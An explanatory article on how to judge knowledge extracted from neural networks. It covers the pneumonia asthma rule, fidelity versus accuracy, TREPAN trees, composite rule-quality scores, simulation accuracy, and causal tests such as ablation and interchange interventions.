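# How to judge whether knowledge extracted from a neural network is correct and useful

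## What does it mean to extract knowledge from a neural network, and how can it go wrong?

Extracting knowledge from a neural network means trying to state what it has learned from its training data in a form people can read, such as a rule, a formula, a labelled concept or an ordinary sentence. Some researchers do this to understand the network itself, for example to find a dangerous tendency before a hospital relies on the network. Others hope to learn about the subject of the training data, such as disease or chess, because the network may have picked up patterns that people have missed. An extraction can be useful for one of these purposes but not for the other.

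A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. It is made up of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function (such as replacing negative totals with zero) and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs come close to the right answers for a large set of examples.

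In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of death. They used the records of 14,199 patients, with 46 findings for each, such as age, temperature and any history of asthma. Their larger networks had two layers of 512 units each between input and output, which means roughly 286,000 weights if every finding enters as a single number.

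Whatever such a network has learned about asthma is in those weights, but they contain no statement about asthma. The asthma entry feeds all 512 units of the first layer. Each unit also takes in the other 45 findings, and the second layer mixes the results again. The effect of asthma on the output therefore depends on many numbers at once and can differ from patient to patient. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) describes a network's knowledge as "concealed in a large amount of connections". The same holds for today's far larger language models. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own systems work.

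### Forms of extracted knowledge

The target network is the network under study, and extracted knowledge is anything a researcher draws from it and presents as something it has learned. The oldest form is the rule, such as "if the patient has a history of asthma, the risk of death is lower". *Evaluation Metrics for Symbolic Knowledge Extracted from Machine Learning Black Boxes* (Sabbatini and Calegari, 2022) describes the usual formats for rules: lists, tables with one rule per row, and decision trees, where each path from the root to a leaf is one rule. A surrogate is a rule set or tree that can make predictions in the network's place. TREPAN, an algorithm that Craven and Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, builds a surrogate tree by querying the network and fitting the tree to its outputs.

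A formula can be a surrogate too. Tan and colleagues approximated their networks by a sum of curves, one for each finding:

risk score = h₀ + h₁(age) + h₂(temperature) + h₃(asthma) + …

The score is the logarithm of the odds of dying. Each curve shows how the score changes across the range of one finding. For a yes-or-no finding such as asthma, the curve has only two values. In the pneumonia records, 10.86% of patients died, which corresponds to a score of about −2.1. If a history of asthma lowered the score by 0.5 (an invented figure), an average patient's predicted risk would fall from 10.9% to 6.9%. A doctor can read, question, and change the asthma term.

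Other forms of extracted knowledge come from inside the network. For any input, each unit produces a number, and the numbers at one layer are that layer's activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from these activations. For example, a researcher could run the pneumonia records through the network, save each patient's 512 second-layer activations, and train a probe to identify from them which patients have diabetes. If the probe works on new patients, the activations carry that information, though the network may not use it. If a probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, its weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations. A direction that represents a concept in this way is called a concept vector.

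A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find concepts in a network's activations without the researcher choosing them in advance, as a probe requires. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the version that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position*, the SAE turns a list x of D activations into a list z of M numbers, where M can be larger than D, and sets all but the K largest numbers in z to zero. It then rebuilds the activations as x̂ = Wz + b. Training adjusts the SAE, including W and b, to make the squared difference between x̂ and x small. The reasoning is that a collection of texts covers many concepts but a single sentence touches only a few, so limiting the SAE to a few dictionary entries at a time should make each entry represent roughly one concept.

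Each entry in the dictionary is called a feature. (The word can also mean any single direction in activation space, whether or not an SAE found it.) To label a feature, researchers commonly show a language model some texts that activate the feature strongly and some that do not, and ask the model how the two groups differ. Early SAEs produced features with labels such as "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers". Researchers need the dictionary because single units are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

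An extraction can also be free text. A verbalizer is a language model that turns another model's activations into sentences, which are the easiest form of extraction to read.

Researchers can test these results by ablation, which means removing or neutralising part of the network and observing what changes. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a unit that seems to detect dogs. If only that unit detects dogs, removing it should make the network worse at recognising them. Ablation provides causal evidence, whereas a probe finds only a correlation between activations and a property.

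### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) told the story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Neural networks came out ahead. On one data set the best network reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler model that adds up one weighted term per finding. (AUROC is here the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; guessing gives 0.5.)

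Another program in the comparison learned rules from the records. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules. One was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but when the project team asked them about the rule, they said after some thought that it was probably a true pattern in the data, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract. Hospitals tended to admit asthmatics with pneumonia at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients.

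Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatics die when they get intensive care and 20% would die without it, while 11% of other patients die under ordinary care. If every asthmatic in the records had intensive care, the recorded death rates are 5% for asthmatics and 11% for other patients, and the rule describes the records correctly. But a hospital that used the rule to decide who could go home would expose its asthmatics to the 20% risk. Collecting more records of the same kind would not help anyone find the mistake, because they would also contain no asthmatics who went without intensive care. The doctors recognised it because they knew something that was not in the data.

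The team decided against using the neural networks on patients. It could have dealt with asthma, for instance by retraining without the asthmatic patients, but it worried that nobody could tell which similar patterns the networks had also picked up. For example, if pregnant women also got more aggressive treatment, a network might rate pregnancy as protective. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could correct this by changing a single weight. When Caruana and colleagues trained a readable additive model on the 14,199 records two decades later, the asthma pattern appeared again. The model also showed apparent benefits from chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which Caruana and colleagues suspected had a similar cause.

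One link in the asthma story is weaker than people often assume, because nobody extracted the rule from the neural networks. Caruana and colleagues inferred that if the rule learner had found the pattern, then "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too"; in slides from two years later, Caruana (2017) wrote "probably". The inference is plausible, since several quite different methods found the pattern, but a rule in one model is only indirect evidence about another. A simple direct check would have been to set asthma to "yes" and then to "no" for every patient, leave everything else unchanged, and compare the network's outputs. Tan and colleagues ran this type of check on a network for credit data. Their surrogate had shown the score rising with the months since a customer last opened an account, where the data's publishers expected it to fall. When they varied that entry across its range,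 the network's output rose for 70% of the samples. In their work on the pneumonia networks, they looked closely at blood oxygen and breathing rate rather than asthma.

### Four questions

The asthma rule correctly described the models that contained it and matched the records, but acting on it could have killed people. Extracted knowledge therefore needs more than a single verdict of "good" or "bad", and four questions cover most of what can go wrong.

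Extracted knowledge should be faithful to the target network. The usual first measure is fidelity, which is how often the extracted description gives the same output as the network. But two procedures can give the same output for different reasons, so faithfulness also requires the extracted knowledge to reflect what the network represents and computes to reach that output.

Extracted knowledge is correct if it is true of the world, and only a definite claim can be judged this way. "Asthma lowers risk" is ambiguous. It can mean that asthmatics with pneumonia died less often in these hospitals, which is true, or that asthma protects against death from pneumonia, which is false. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) treats correctness as dependent on how people will use a model. The unrepaired pneumonia model is a good one for health insurers, who need to forecast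 deaths under existing care, but it needs repair before it guides treatment.

Extracted knowledge is new if a stated body of earlier human knowledge lacked it, so whether it counts as new depends heavily on which body is chosen. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for discovering "unknown" concepts, by which they mean concepts that the researcher could not have named in advance as the answer to the question at hand. The concept itself may be familiar. For example, a researcher who finds that surprise in a headline predicts clicks has learned something about headlines, but already knew what surprise was.

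Extracted knowledge is useful if it helps a person or system do a stated task better than they could without it. Sabbatini and Calegari point out that a simple rule with perfect accuracy is useless if it covers only a tiny part of the possible cases.

Each of these can fail while the other three hold. In the table, the asthma and cancer examples come from the pneumonia models, and the other two are hypothetical.

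| What fails | Example | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | A surrogate smooths over an error of the network, and so contains a rule that the network does not follow | The rule is true of patients, missing from the medical literature, and improves decisions about admission |
| Correctness | "Asthma lowers the risk of death", taken as a claim about what asthma does to a patient | The model contains the pattern, it ran against what doctors expected, and it helps an insurer forecast deaths |
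| Novelty | "Cancer raises the risk of dying from pneumonia" | The model contains the pattern, it is true, and it would help a newcomer sort patients by risk |
| Usefulness | A rule about a combination of test results that one patient in 100,000 has | The network follows the rule, it is true, and nobody had noticed it |

Tan and colleagues tested how far a faithful description of a network can be from the truth, using data generated by a function they had written. The function's values ran from about −6.6 to 8.7. A small network with only eight hidden units learned it badly, with a root mean square error of 0.48. The surrogates of that network differed from it by only 0.14, so they described the network fairly well, but their curves showed the gist of the true function without its details. A larger network had an error of 0.14, its surrogates differed from it by at most 0.08, and their curves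 came much closer to the truth. Tan and colleagues also used the curves to predict where each network would do well or badly. The small network's error fell from 0.48 to 0.42 on points where its curves matched the truth, and the large network's error rose from 0.14 to 0.17 on points where its curves differed from it. These changes are modest, but they suggest that the mistakes in the curves came from the networks.

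### From rule extraction to microscope AI

Zhou dates rule extraction to the end of the 1980s, when S. I. Gallant used a neural network as the knowledge base of an expert system (a program that gives specialist advice) and wrote a routine that drew rules from it to explain its conclusions. By the middle of the next decade there were enough methods to need a common yardstick. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) supplied one in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. It had four criteria, which Zhou defines as follows:

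- Accuracy: the share of test cases that the rules classify correctly.
- Fidelity: the share of test cases on which the rules and the network give the same answer.
- Consistency: whether rules from separate training runs classify the test cases alike.
- Comprehensibility: how many rules there are, and how many conditions each one has.

The asthma rule would do well on all four criteria. It has a single condition, different learning methods kept finding it, and it fits test records from hospitals that treat asthmatics in the same way. Accuracy here means only that a rule agrees with held-out data, not that it is true of the world. None of the criteria measures novelty or usefulness.

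Zhou argued that accuracy and fidelity conflict. Suppose a network correctly classifies 90 of 100 test patients as high or low risk. Rules that copy it perfectly also get 90 right, while rules that correct four of its errors get 94 right but agree with the network on only 96 patients. Zhou concluded that researchers had confused two goals, and that someone who wants an accurate and readable system should ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network should ignore accuracy.

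That division works when there are test cases with known answers. It works less well for a claim that nobody can check yet, because the best reason to believe the claim may be that a very successful network relies on it. If the network doesn't rely on it, that reason disappears, so anyone who wants to learn about the world from the network also has to care about faithfulness.

Learning from networks in this way later became known as microscope AI. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) is Hubinger's account of the idea as held by Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of networks. People would train a model to predict data, inspect it to find out what it had learned, and use those insights in their own decisions, instead of building an AI system that acts in the world. Olah's example was using a microscope on Google Translate to get the linguistic knowledge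 implicit in the network, rather than just translations. He thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with systems that act for themselves, and he had more hope for other uses of interpretability, chiefly catching faults before a system goes into use.

Räuker and colleagues expect the approach to be especially valuable for systems that outperform people, such as the chess program AlphaZero, but the knowledge in those systems may also be the hardest to judge. Olah guessed that a network's concepts become clearer to people as networks improve, up to about human level, and that beyond it they stay sharp but become alien. The pneumonia team could ask doctors who had treated such patients about its strange rule, but nobody has comparable experience with a concept that no human expert has ever used.

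## How closely does an extracted description predict what the network does?

The simplest test of an extracted description is its fidelity, which researchers usually report next to accuracy, coverage and complexity. For a set of n test inputs, write N(x) for the network's answer to input x, R(x) for the answer of the extracted rules, and h(x) for the true answer. Then:

- fidelity = (number of inputs where R(x) = N(x)) / n
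- accuracy = (number of inputs where R(x) = h(x)) / n
- coverage = (number of inputs for which the rules give any answer) / n
- complexity = the number of rules, or the number of conditions in all the rules together

The first two are Zhou's definitions, written as counts. When the outputs are numbers, such as risk scores, exact matches are rare, so researchers use the average difference between the two outputs instead.

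Coverage affects how to interpret the other figures. Suppose a list of rules gives an answer for 600 of 1,000 patients and matches the network on 570 of them. Its fidelity is 95% if unanswered cases are excluded and 57% if they count as mismatches. A decision tree avoids this problem because every input reaches a leaf. Sabbatini and Calegari note that one can also measure coverage by sampling points from the space of possible inputs, but that the result may mean little when real data leave large parts of that space empty.

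### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik built their TREPAN algorithm around fidelity. An ordinary tree-learning program has to make do with the examples in its data set, and the deeper it goes into the tree, the fewer examples remain to choose each question. But a trained network can label any number of new inputs. TREPAN uses this as follows:

1. It runs the training examples through the network and replaces their true labels with the network's answers. From here on, the tree learns to copy the network, mistakes included.
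2. It picks the unfinished node where a new question could raise fidelity most. The score of a node is the share of inputs that reach it, times the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with 10% disagreement, scores 0.04. One that 10% of inputs reach, with 50% disagreement, scores 0.05 and goes first.
3. It makes up extra inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that node, and asks the network to classify them. In the experiments, TREPAN looked at no fewer than 1,000 cases, real and made up, before it chose a question.
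4. It finds the single yes-or-no question that best separates the network's answers, then tries to improve it by adding conditions. The result can be an "m-of-n" question, for example whether a patient has at least two of fever, fast breathing and low blood pressure.
5. It turns a node into a leaf once it is confident that nearly all inputs there get the same answer from the network. It stops altogether when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

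TREPAN doesn't use the network's internal structure, so it works on any classifier. Craven and Shavlik tested it on four tasks, with networks that had at most 40 hidden units. For comparison, they grew trees directly from the data with C4.5, a standard program at the time.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
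| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On every task, the tree that copied the network was more accurate than the tree that learned from the data, although the difference was not statistically significant on promoters (stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene). This was a good result in the mid-1990s, but the networks were tiny by today's standards, so it is weak evidence of how well a small tree could copy a modern network.

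### Fidelity and accuracy

A fidelity figure puts only loose limits on the accuracy of the extracted rules. Suppose a network sorts 1,000 patients into high and low risk and gets 900 right, and the rules agree with it on 950. With only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right about each of the other 50 patients. The rules get 950 right if the network is wrong about all 50, and 850 right if the network is right about all 50. Their accuracy can therefore lie anywhere from 85% to 95%, so someone who knows only the fidelity and the network's accuracy can't tell whether the rules are more or less accurate than the network.

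In the promoter results, the trees disagreed with the networks on 14.3% of cases and were 3 percentage points less accurate. By the same arithmetic, the trees must have corrected the networks on 5.65% of cases and made new mistakes on 8.65%. The networks were wrong on 9.4% of cases, so the trees corrected about three-fifths of the networks' errors. Anyone who studied these trees to find out where the networks fail would have missed most of the failures.

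Zhou called this conflict between the two measures the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. When the network gets a case wrong, a rule cannot both copy the network and be right. He had already met this problem in an extraction algorithm he wrote with two colleagues. Depending on its settings, the algorithm could produce rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, or with moderate fidelity and high accuracy, and they had not said which setting to prefer.

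Zhou argued that how closely extracted rules should match the network depends on the goal. He distinguished rule extraction *using* neural networks, which aims to produce an accurate and readable system, from rule extraction *for* neural networks, which aims to understand the network itself. Several researchers had observed that their extracted rules generalised better than the original network. Zhou considered this welcome in a system that people will use but undesirable in a description of the network, because rules that outperform the network cannot show how it works.

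The argument is sound, but it depends on people knowing which of the two goals they have. Craven observed in his doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), that people often apply a learning method both to get a working system and to understand the data better. When true answers are available, researchers have little reason to choose just one measure. They can count separately the cases where the rules and the network are both right, where only one is right, and where both are wrong, and look at examples of each.

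### Agreement that comes too easily

When a network gives nearly everyone the same answer, a description can match most of its answers without containing any information about the network. If the network classifies 950 of 1,000 patients as low risk and 50 as high risk, a rule that classifies every patient as low risk has a fidelity of 95%.

One remedy is to work out fidelity separately for each of the network's answers and average the results. Another is to correct for chance with Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters:

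κ = (fidelity − chance) / (1 − chance)

Chance agreement is how often the rules and the network would match if each kept its overall rates of "high" and "low" answers but assigned them to patients at random. For the constant rule, chance agreement is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so κ is 0. The table compares the constant rule with two invented rule sets.

| Rules | Matches among the network's 950 "low" | Matches among its 50 "high" | Fidelity | Average over the two answers | κ |
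|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "low" | 950 | 0 | 95% | 50% | 0 |
| Rule set A | 925 | 25 | 95% | 73.7% | 0.47 |
| Rule set B | 900 | 50 | 95% | 97.4% | 0.64 |

All three have the same fidelity, but rule set B identifies every patient that the network classifies as high risk, A identifies half of them, and the constant rule identifies none. The two corrected scores also measure slightly different things. B's average is close to perfect, but its κ is only 0.64, because the network classifies half of the patients that B labels high risk as low risk. The per-class figures are the easiest to interpret and take no extra work to report. The fidelities that Craven and Shavlik published are uncorrected agreement rates.

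### Which inputs to test on

Fidelity is an average over a particular set of inputs, so it can change when the inputs do, even if the network and the rules stay the same. For example, a set of rules might match the network on 98% of patients without kidney disease but only 60% of patients with it. At a hospital where 2% of patients have kidney disease, overall fidelity would be 0.98 × 98% + 0.02 × 60%, or about 97%. At a specialist hospital where 30% of patients have it, fidelity would be about 87%. The first hospital's overall figure would barely reflect how poorly the rules match the network on patients with kidney disease.

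Made-up inputs can also be unrealistic. TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, based on how often that value occurs in the training data, so with hospital records it could produce a pregnant patient aged 85. The network would give an answer, but its training never shaped its behaviour on such cases. If TREPAN uses up its limited queries on them, the resulting tree may describe real patients less well. This is a fault if the goal is to predict how the network will behave on next month's patients, which should be tested on realistic cases. Someone worried about strange inputs needs to include them in the test. Craven and Shavlik used made-up cases to grow their trees but measured fidelity on held-out real cases.

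### Complexity

A large enough tree could copy a network on almost any set of inputs, but nobody could read it. Craven and Shavlik limited the size of TREPAN's trees for this reason, and noted that in some domains only a very large tree would reach high fidelity. Extra rules don't always improve accuracy, though. Sabbatini and Calegari's *Symbolic Knowledge Quality Evaluation with WInd* reports one set of experiments with tumour data in which going from three rules to six raised the rules' accuracy from 90% to 93% for one classifier and lowered it from 92% to 91% for another.

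It is also unclear what to count when measuring a tree's size. Craven and Shavlik counted both the questions in a tree and the conditions inside those questions. On the protein-coding task, TREPAN's trees were much smaller by both counts, averaging 10 questions and 36 conditions, while C4.5's trees averaged 155 of each. On the promoter task, TREPAN's trees had fewer questions than C4.5's (9.2 against 11.2) but more conditions (23.8 against 11.2).

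Sabbatini and Calegari (2022) explain why such counts can mislead about readability. The test "are at least four of these nine conditions true?" fits on one short line, but 126 different sets of four conditions would satisfy it. In an ordered list, the fourth rule applies only if the first three did not, so a reader has to keep all four in mind. They conclude that whole rules are easy to count, but that nobody has a good way to score how hard an individual rule is to understand.

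### Composite scores

An automatic search through hundreds of candidate rule sets needs one number to rank them by. Sabbatini and Calegari (2025), in *ICE*, proposed a score that multiplies a performance term, a readability term and the coverage c:

ICE = P × R × c

P = 1 / (1 + e^(5(φ(1 − p) − 1)))

R = 1 / (1 + e^(0.3ρr − 5))

Here p is a performance measure such as accuracy, and r is the number of rules. The user sets the weights φ and ρ to say how much performance and brevity matter, and 1 is the neutral value for both. Their example compares four rules that are 95% accurate with a single rule that is 75% accurate, both with full coverage. Putting these into the formulas gives:

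| Weights | Four rules, 95% accurate | One rule, 75% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| φ = 1, ρ = 1 | 0.970 | 0.968 |
| φ = 0.5, ρ = 2 (brevity matters more) | 0.924 | 0.976 |
| φ = 2, ρ = 0.5 (performance matters more) | 0.977 | 0.917 |

Sabbatini and Calegari present the change of winner as an advantage, since users want different things. But the first row is strange, because with neutral weights, a rule set that makes five times as many mistakes gets practically the same score for being three rules shorter. A single rule that is right half the time, no better than a coin toss on a balanced two-way question, would still score 0.92. This happens because of the fixed numbers in the formulas, 5 and 0.3, which Sabbatini and Calegari chose to give the curves a convenient shape. These numbers work as a second set of weights, which a user who adjusts only φ and ρ may overlook.

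They later proposed WInd, which uses losses instead (p is now the error rate, and c the share of cases without an answer) and adds a weight ξ for coverage:

WInd = e^(−3φp²) × e^(−0.01ρr²) × e^(−8ξc²)

WInd was tested on eight rule sets that describe two simple classifiers of breast tumours. Neither classifier is a neural network, but the score works the same way for any model. With all weights at 1, a pair of rules with 92% accuracy and 94% coverage scored highest, at 0.92. A three-rule tree with the same accuracy and full coverage scored 0.90. When the weights on accuracy and coverage were raised to 3 and the weight on size was halved, the tree scored 0.91 and the pair of rules 0.86.

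The paper prints the tree's three rules. The first classifies a tumour as benign if a certain radius is at most 16.30, the second does the same if that radius is at most 16.79, and the third classifies everything else as malignant. The first rule is redundant, because any tumour that satisfies it also satisfies the second. Without it, the tree would classify every tumour the same way with two rules, and its score at neutral weights would rise from 0.90 to 0.94, enough to beat the winner. So the ranking depended on how the extraction program happened to write the rules.

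Both scores also allow p, the performance term, to measure either accuracy (agreement with the true answers) or fidelity (agreement with the model that the rules describe), and the final number doesn't show which was used. Sabbatini and Calegari acknowledge that the choice of weights in ICE is still subjective and that the number of rules is only a rough proxy for readability. A composite score is reasonable for narrowing down a long list of candidates, but the separate figures are more informative for judging the one that remains.

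### Simulation accuracy

An explanation in ordinary sentences doesn't produce answers by itself, so there is no R(x) to compare with N(x). A reader, who may be a person or a language model, has to work out what it implies. Simulation accuracy measures how well that reader can predict the network's outputs using the explanation. Recent papers distinguish two versions of the test. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, defines forward simulation as predicting the output from an input and its explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an input, its output and the explanation, and then predicts the output for a changed input.

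A reader may predict a network's outputs well without any help from the explanation, just as the constant rule reached 95% fidelity. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore measures how much explanations improve prediction. One language model learns to predict the target's outputs with explanations, a second learns to do it without them, and the score is the difference in their accuracy. If the first gets 96% right and the second 95%, the score is one percentage point. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar comparison, in which people and language models make predictions before and after they see the explanations.

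Researchers don't agree on what simulation accuracy measures. The same paper treats it as a special case of faithfulness, with a person or a language model as the predictor, but also as a way to capture usefulness. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) presents it as a move from faithfulness towards usefulness. The score depends on both, so a low score can mean that the explanation is wrong about the network, or that it is right but the predictor could not use it.

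*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) scores counterfactual simulation on precision and generality. Given the explanation "this patient is high risk because she is 84 and breathing fast", a reader can predict the network's output for other old patients who breathe fast, but not for a young patient with diabetes. The paper calls inputs like the young patient unsimulatable and leaves them out. Precision is the share of the remaining inputs on which the reader's prediction matches the network's output. If the reader makes predictions for five patients and gets four right, precision is 0.8.

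Generality measures how varied the inputs an explanation applies to are. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) defines it as one minus the average similarity between pairs of those inputs. If an explanation applies to three patients whose pairwise similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its generality is 0.2. If the similarities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, its generality is 0.8. Precision and generality should be considered together because an explanation can easily get high precision by claiming very little. For example, "The network will treat an identical patient identically" has perfect precision but almost no generality.

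The same paper extends the method to models that write free text, where nobody could predict the exact wording. The reader instead judges which outputs are possible, and the prediction counts as correct if the actual output is among them. A reader who considers every output possible would never be wrong, so the paper counts an input as simulatable only if the explanation considerably narrows the possibilities.

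### Testing agentic explanations

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) applies simulation accuracy to agentic explanation, where a language model chooses analysis tools, runs them on a target network and writes up the results for a user. The researchers trained three networks to play Crafter, a simulated world where a player gathers materials, makes tools and meets monsters. They rewarded one network for progress towards diamonds, one for hoarding items and one for leaving monsters alone. A good explanation of a move therefore has to reflect the preferences of the network that made it, not just general knowledge of the game.

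FAX splits a draft explanation into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones. For example, one claim might be that the network made a stone pickaxe to get iron. FAX can test this by removing the iron from the scene and running the network again. If the network still makes the pickaxe, FAX deletes or rewrites the claim.

A language model reads the final text and writes five predictions, each naming a change to the scene and the action the explanation implies. The network then plays the changed scene, and the score is the share of predictions that come true. Over 41 scenarios, FAX averaged 0.46. The best of the other methods, which displayed the raw output of the analysis tools, reached 0.20. FAX got 0.17 without the testing step, and 0.18 when Kim and colleagues replaced the tests with a general instruction to reflect on the draft.

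A language model also rated how informative and fluent the explanations were. The untested explanations scored 0.90 for informativeness and 0.99 for fluency, at least as high as FAX, although the predictions that followed from them were wrong five times out of six. Such ratings evidently can't replace checking the explanations against the network.

The size of FAX's lead should be treated with caution. FAX tests its claims by changing the scene and rerunning the network, and the scoring procedure does the same, so FAX has already tried the kind of question it is scored on. Kim and colleagues also point out that they did not compare FAX with a rival method that had the same number of extra network runs but did not aim them at particular claims. No people served as readers, and all the language models came from one family. With a smaller model as the reader, scores were lower, but FAX still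 came first.

Kim and colleagues' score measures only precision. The test questions come from the explanation being tested, so a modest explanation may get easier questions than an ambitious one. They also report the informativeness rating as a partial substitute for measuring generality, but a language model assigns that rating, whereas the precision score comes from running the target network. They suggest adding a set of test scenes that is the same for every explanation.

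They also ran the methods on three familiar data sets, about diabetes, repeat offending and credit. The target models were ensembles of decision trees. A prediction counted as correct if a change moved the model's output in the expected direction, so random guessing would score about 0.5. A language model with no access to the target scored highest, at 0.74, while FAX scored 0.70. The language model could presumably guess that high glucose raises the predicted risk of diabetes, because any competent model of diabetes would have learned that.

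Kim and colleagues then removed the most important input from each data set, such as glucose, and retrained the targets. The score of the language model without access fell to between 0.60 and 0.68 (the paper's text and tables disagree), while FAX's stayed at 0.71. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability: LLM Simulators Can Bypass Explanations* describes a similar weakness. A simulation score on a well-known subject therefore needs a control in which the target departs from common knowledge, or at least a comparison with a reader who has no explanation.

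In one of the Crafter examples, two of the networks chose the same action in the same scene, though they had learned different rules for choosing it. Changing the scene can distinguish such networks if they respond differently to some change. If two networks gave the same output for every possible input but computed it differently, no measure of how well a description predicts outputs could tell them apart, and a researcher would have to intervene on their internal parts.

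## Does the network use what was extracted?

Probes and sparse autoencoders only observe a network's internals, so they can pick up a property that has no effect on the output. Suppose a network copies two input numbers, a and b, into two hidden units, h₁ = a and h₂ = b, and outputs 2 × h₁ + 0 × h₂. A probe on the hidden units recovers b perfectly, because h₂ = b. But the output depends only on a, so overwriting h₂ with a different number would not change the output.

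The same thing can happen in larger networks. In the pneumonia networks, the diabetes entry feeds every unit of the first layer, so traces of it can reach the second layer even if they don't change the risk score. A probe can also succeed because of a correlation. If a network encodes age, a probe for retired patients will work quite well, even though the records contain nothing about retirement. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of such research, describes this as a mismatch between measurement and claim, because researchers show that they can decode a concept but report that the network computes it.

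SAE features have a similar weakness. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) measured it in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million weights, on a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and the logit difference is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. The difference averaged 3.73 in these tests, and the right name always scored higher.

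Munigety found SAE features that responded strongly to one name and hardly at all to the others. Ablating such a feature lowered the logit difference by about 0.7, so the model did use it. But ablating fifteen of them at once still left the model right on 98% of the prompts. Accuracy is a blunt measure here, because the logit difference can fall a long way before the wrong name wins. The fifteen features also accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the whole SAE, so plenty of information remained for the model to use. The most selective features tended to have less effect on the output (a correlation of −0.56), so ranking these features by selectivity would have got their importance largely backwards. These results come from one small model and a pool of 16 names.

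### Ablation and amplification

Ablation can show whether a network uses a particular internal value. Researchers run the network on an input, run it again with that value replaced, and compare the outputs. The result can depend on the replacement they choose. Suppose a unit usually has values between 8 and 12, with an average of 10, and has the value 12 for a particular patient. Replacing it with the average changes it by only 2, while replacing it with zero changes it by 12 and puts it far outside its usual range in training. Using zero may therefore change the output much more, even if the unit carries very little information about the patient.

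Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe four common choices for the value that replaces a component's activation: zero, random noise, the average over a set of inputs, and the value from another input. They prefer the last two, which keep the network closer to its normal range. These two also remove only the information that differs between inputs. If every input is an English sentence about two people, the average still contains what those sentences have in common.

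Amplification works in the opposite direction. The researcher adds a multiple of a feature's direction d to the activations h:

h′ = h + αd

If turning up an "asthma" direction lowers the predicted risk, later parts of the network respond to that direction. But a large α can push the activations far beyond anything real patients produce. The experiment then shows that the direction can affect the output, but not that the network relies on it for real patients. The evidence is more convincing if the effect appears when α is small enough to keep the activations within the range seen in real patients.

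Both methods show that something matters but reveal little about what it represents. If ablating a unit ruins a network's arithmetic, the unit might hold a sum, a single digit or a signal that the task is arithmetic.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests a more specific claim by moving a value from one run of the network to another. Suppose a network adds three digits, a, b and c, and a researcher claims that it first computes S = a + b and that a certain group of units holds S. The test has four steps:

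1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and save the activations of the units in question. If the claim is right, they represent 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite those units with the saved activations.
4. Compare the output with the prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

If the output stays at 6, the swap had no effect. If it is 15, the units probably carry the whole answer to the source problem. Since a single success could be luck, researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that come out as predicted:

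IIA = (number of swaps with the predicted output) / (number of swaps)

If 90 of 100 swaps give the predicted output, IIA is 0.9.

The pairs have to be chosen so that rival claims lead to different predicted outputs. In the example, every digit of the source is 3 larger than the matching digit of the base, so the output would also have been 12 if the units held b + c or a + c. With (2, 4, 7) as the source, the output would be 9 if the units held a + b, 11 if they held a + c, and 12 if they held b + c.

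The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) used interchange interventions to compare methods for finding such values in language models. One claim in the paper was that a model adding two-digit numbers works out whether to carry a one. Take 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source. Only the base needs a carry, so swapping in the source's carry value should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

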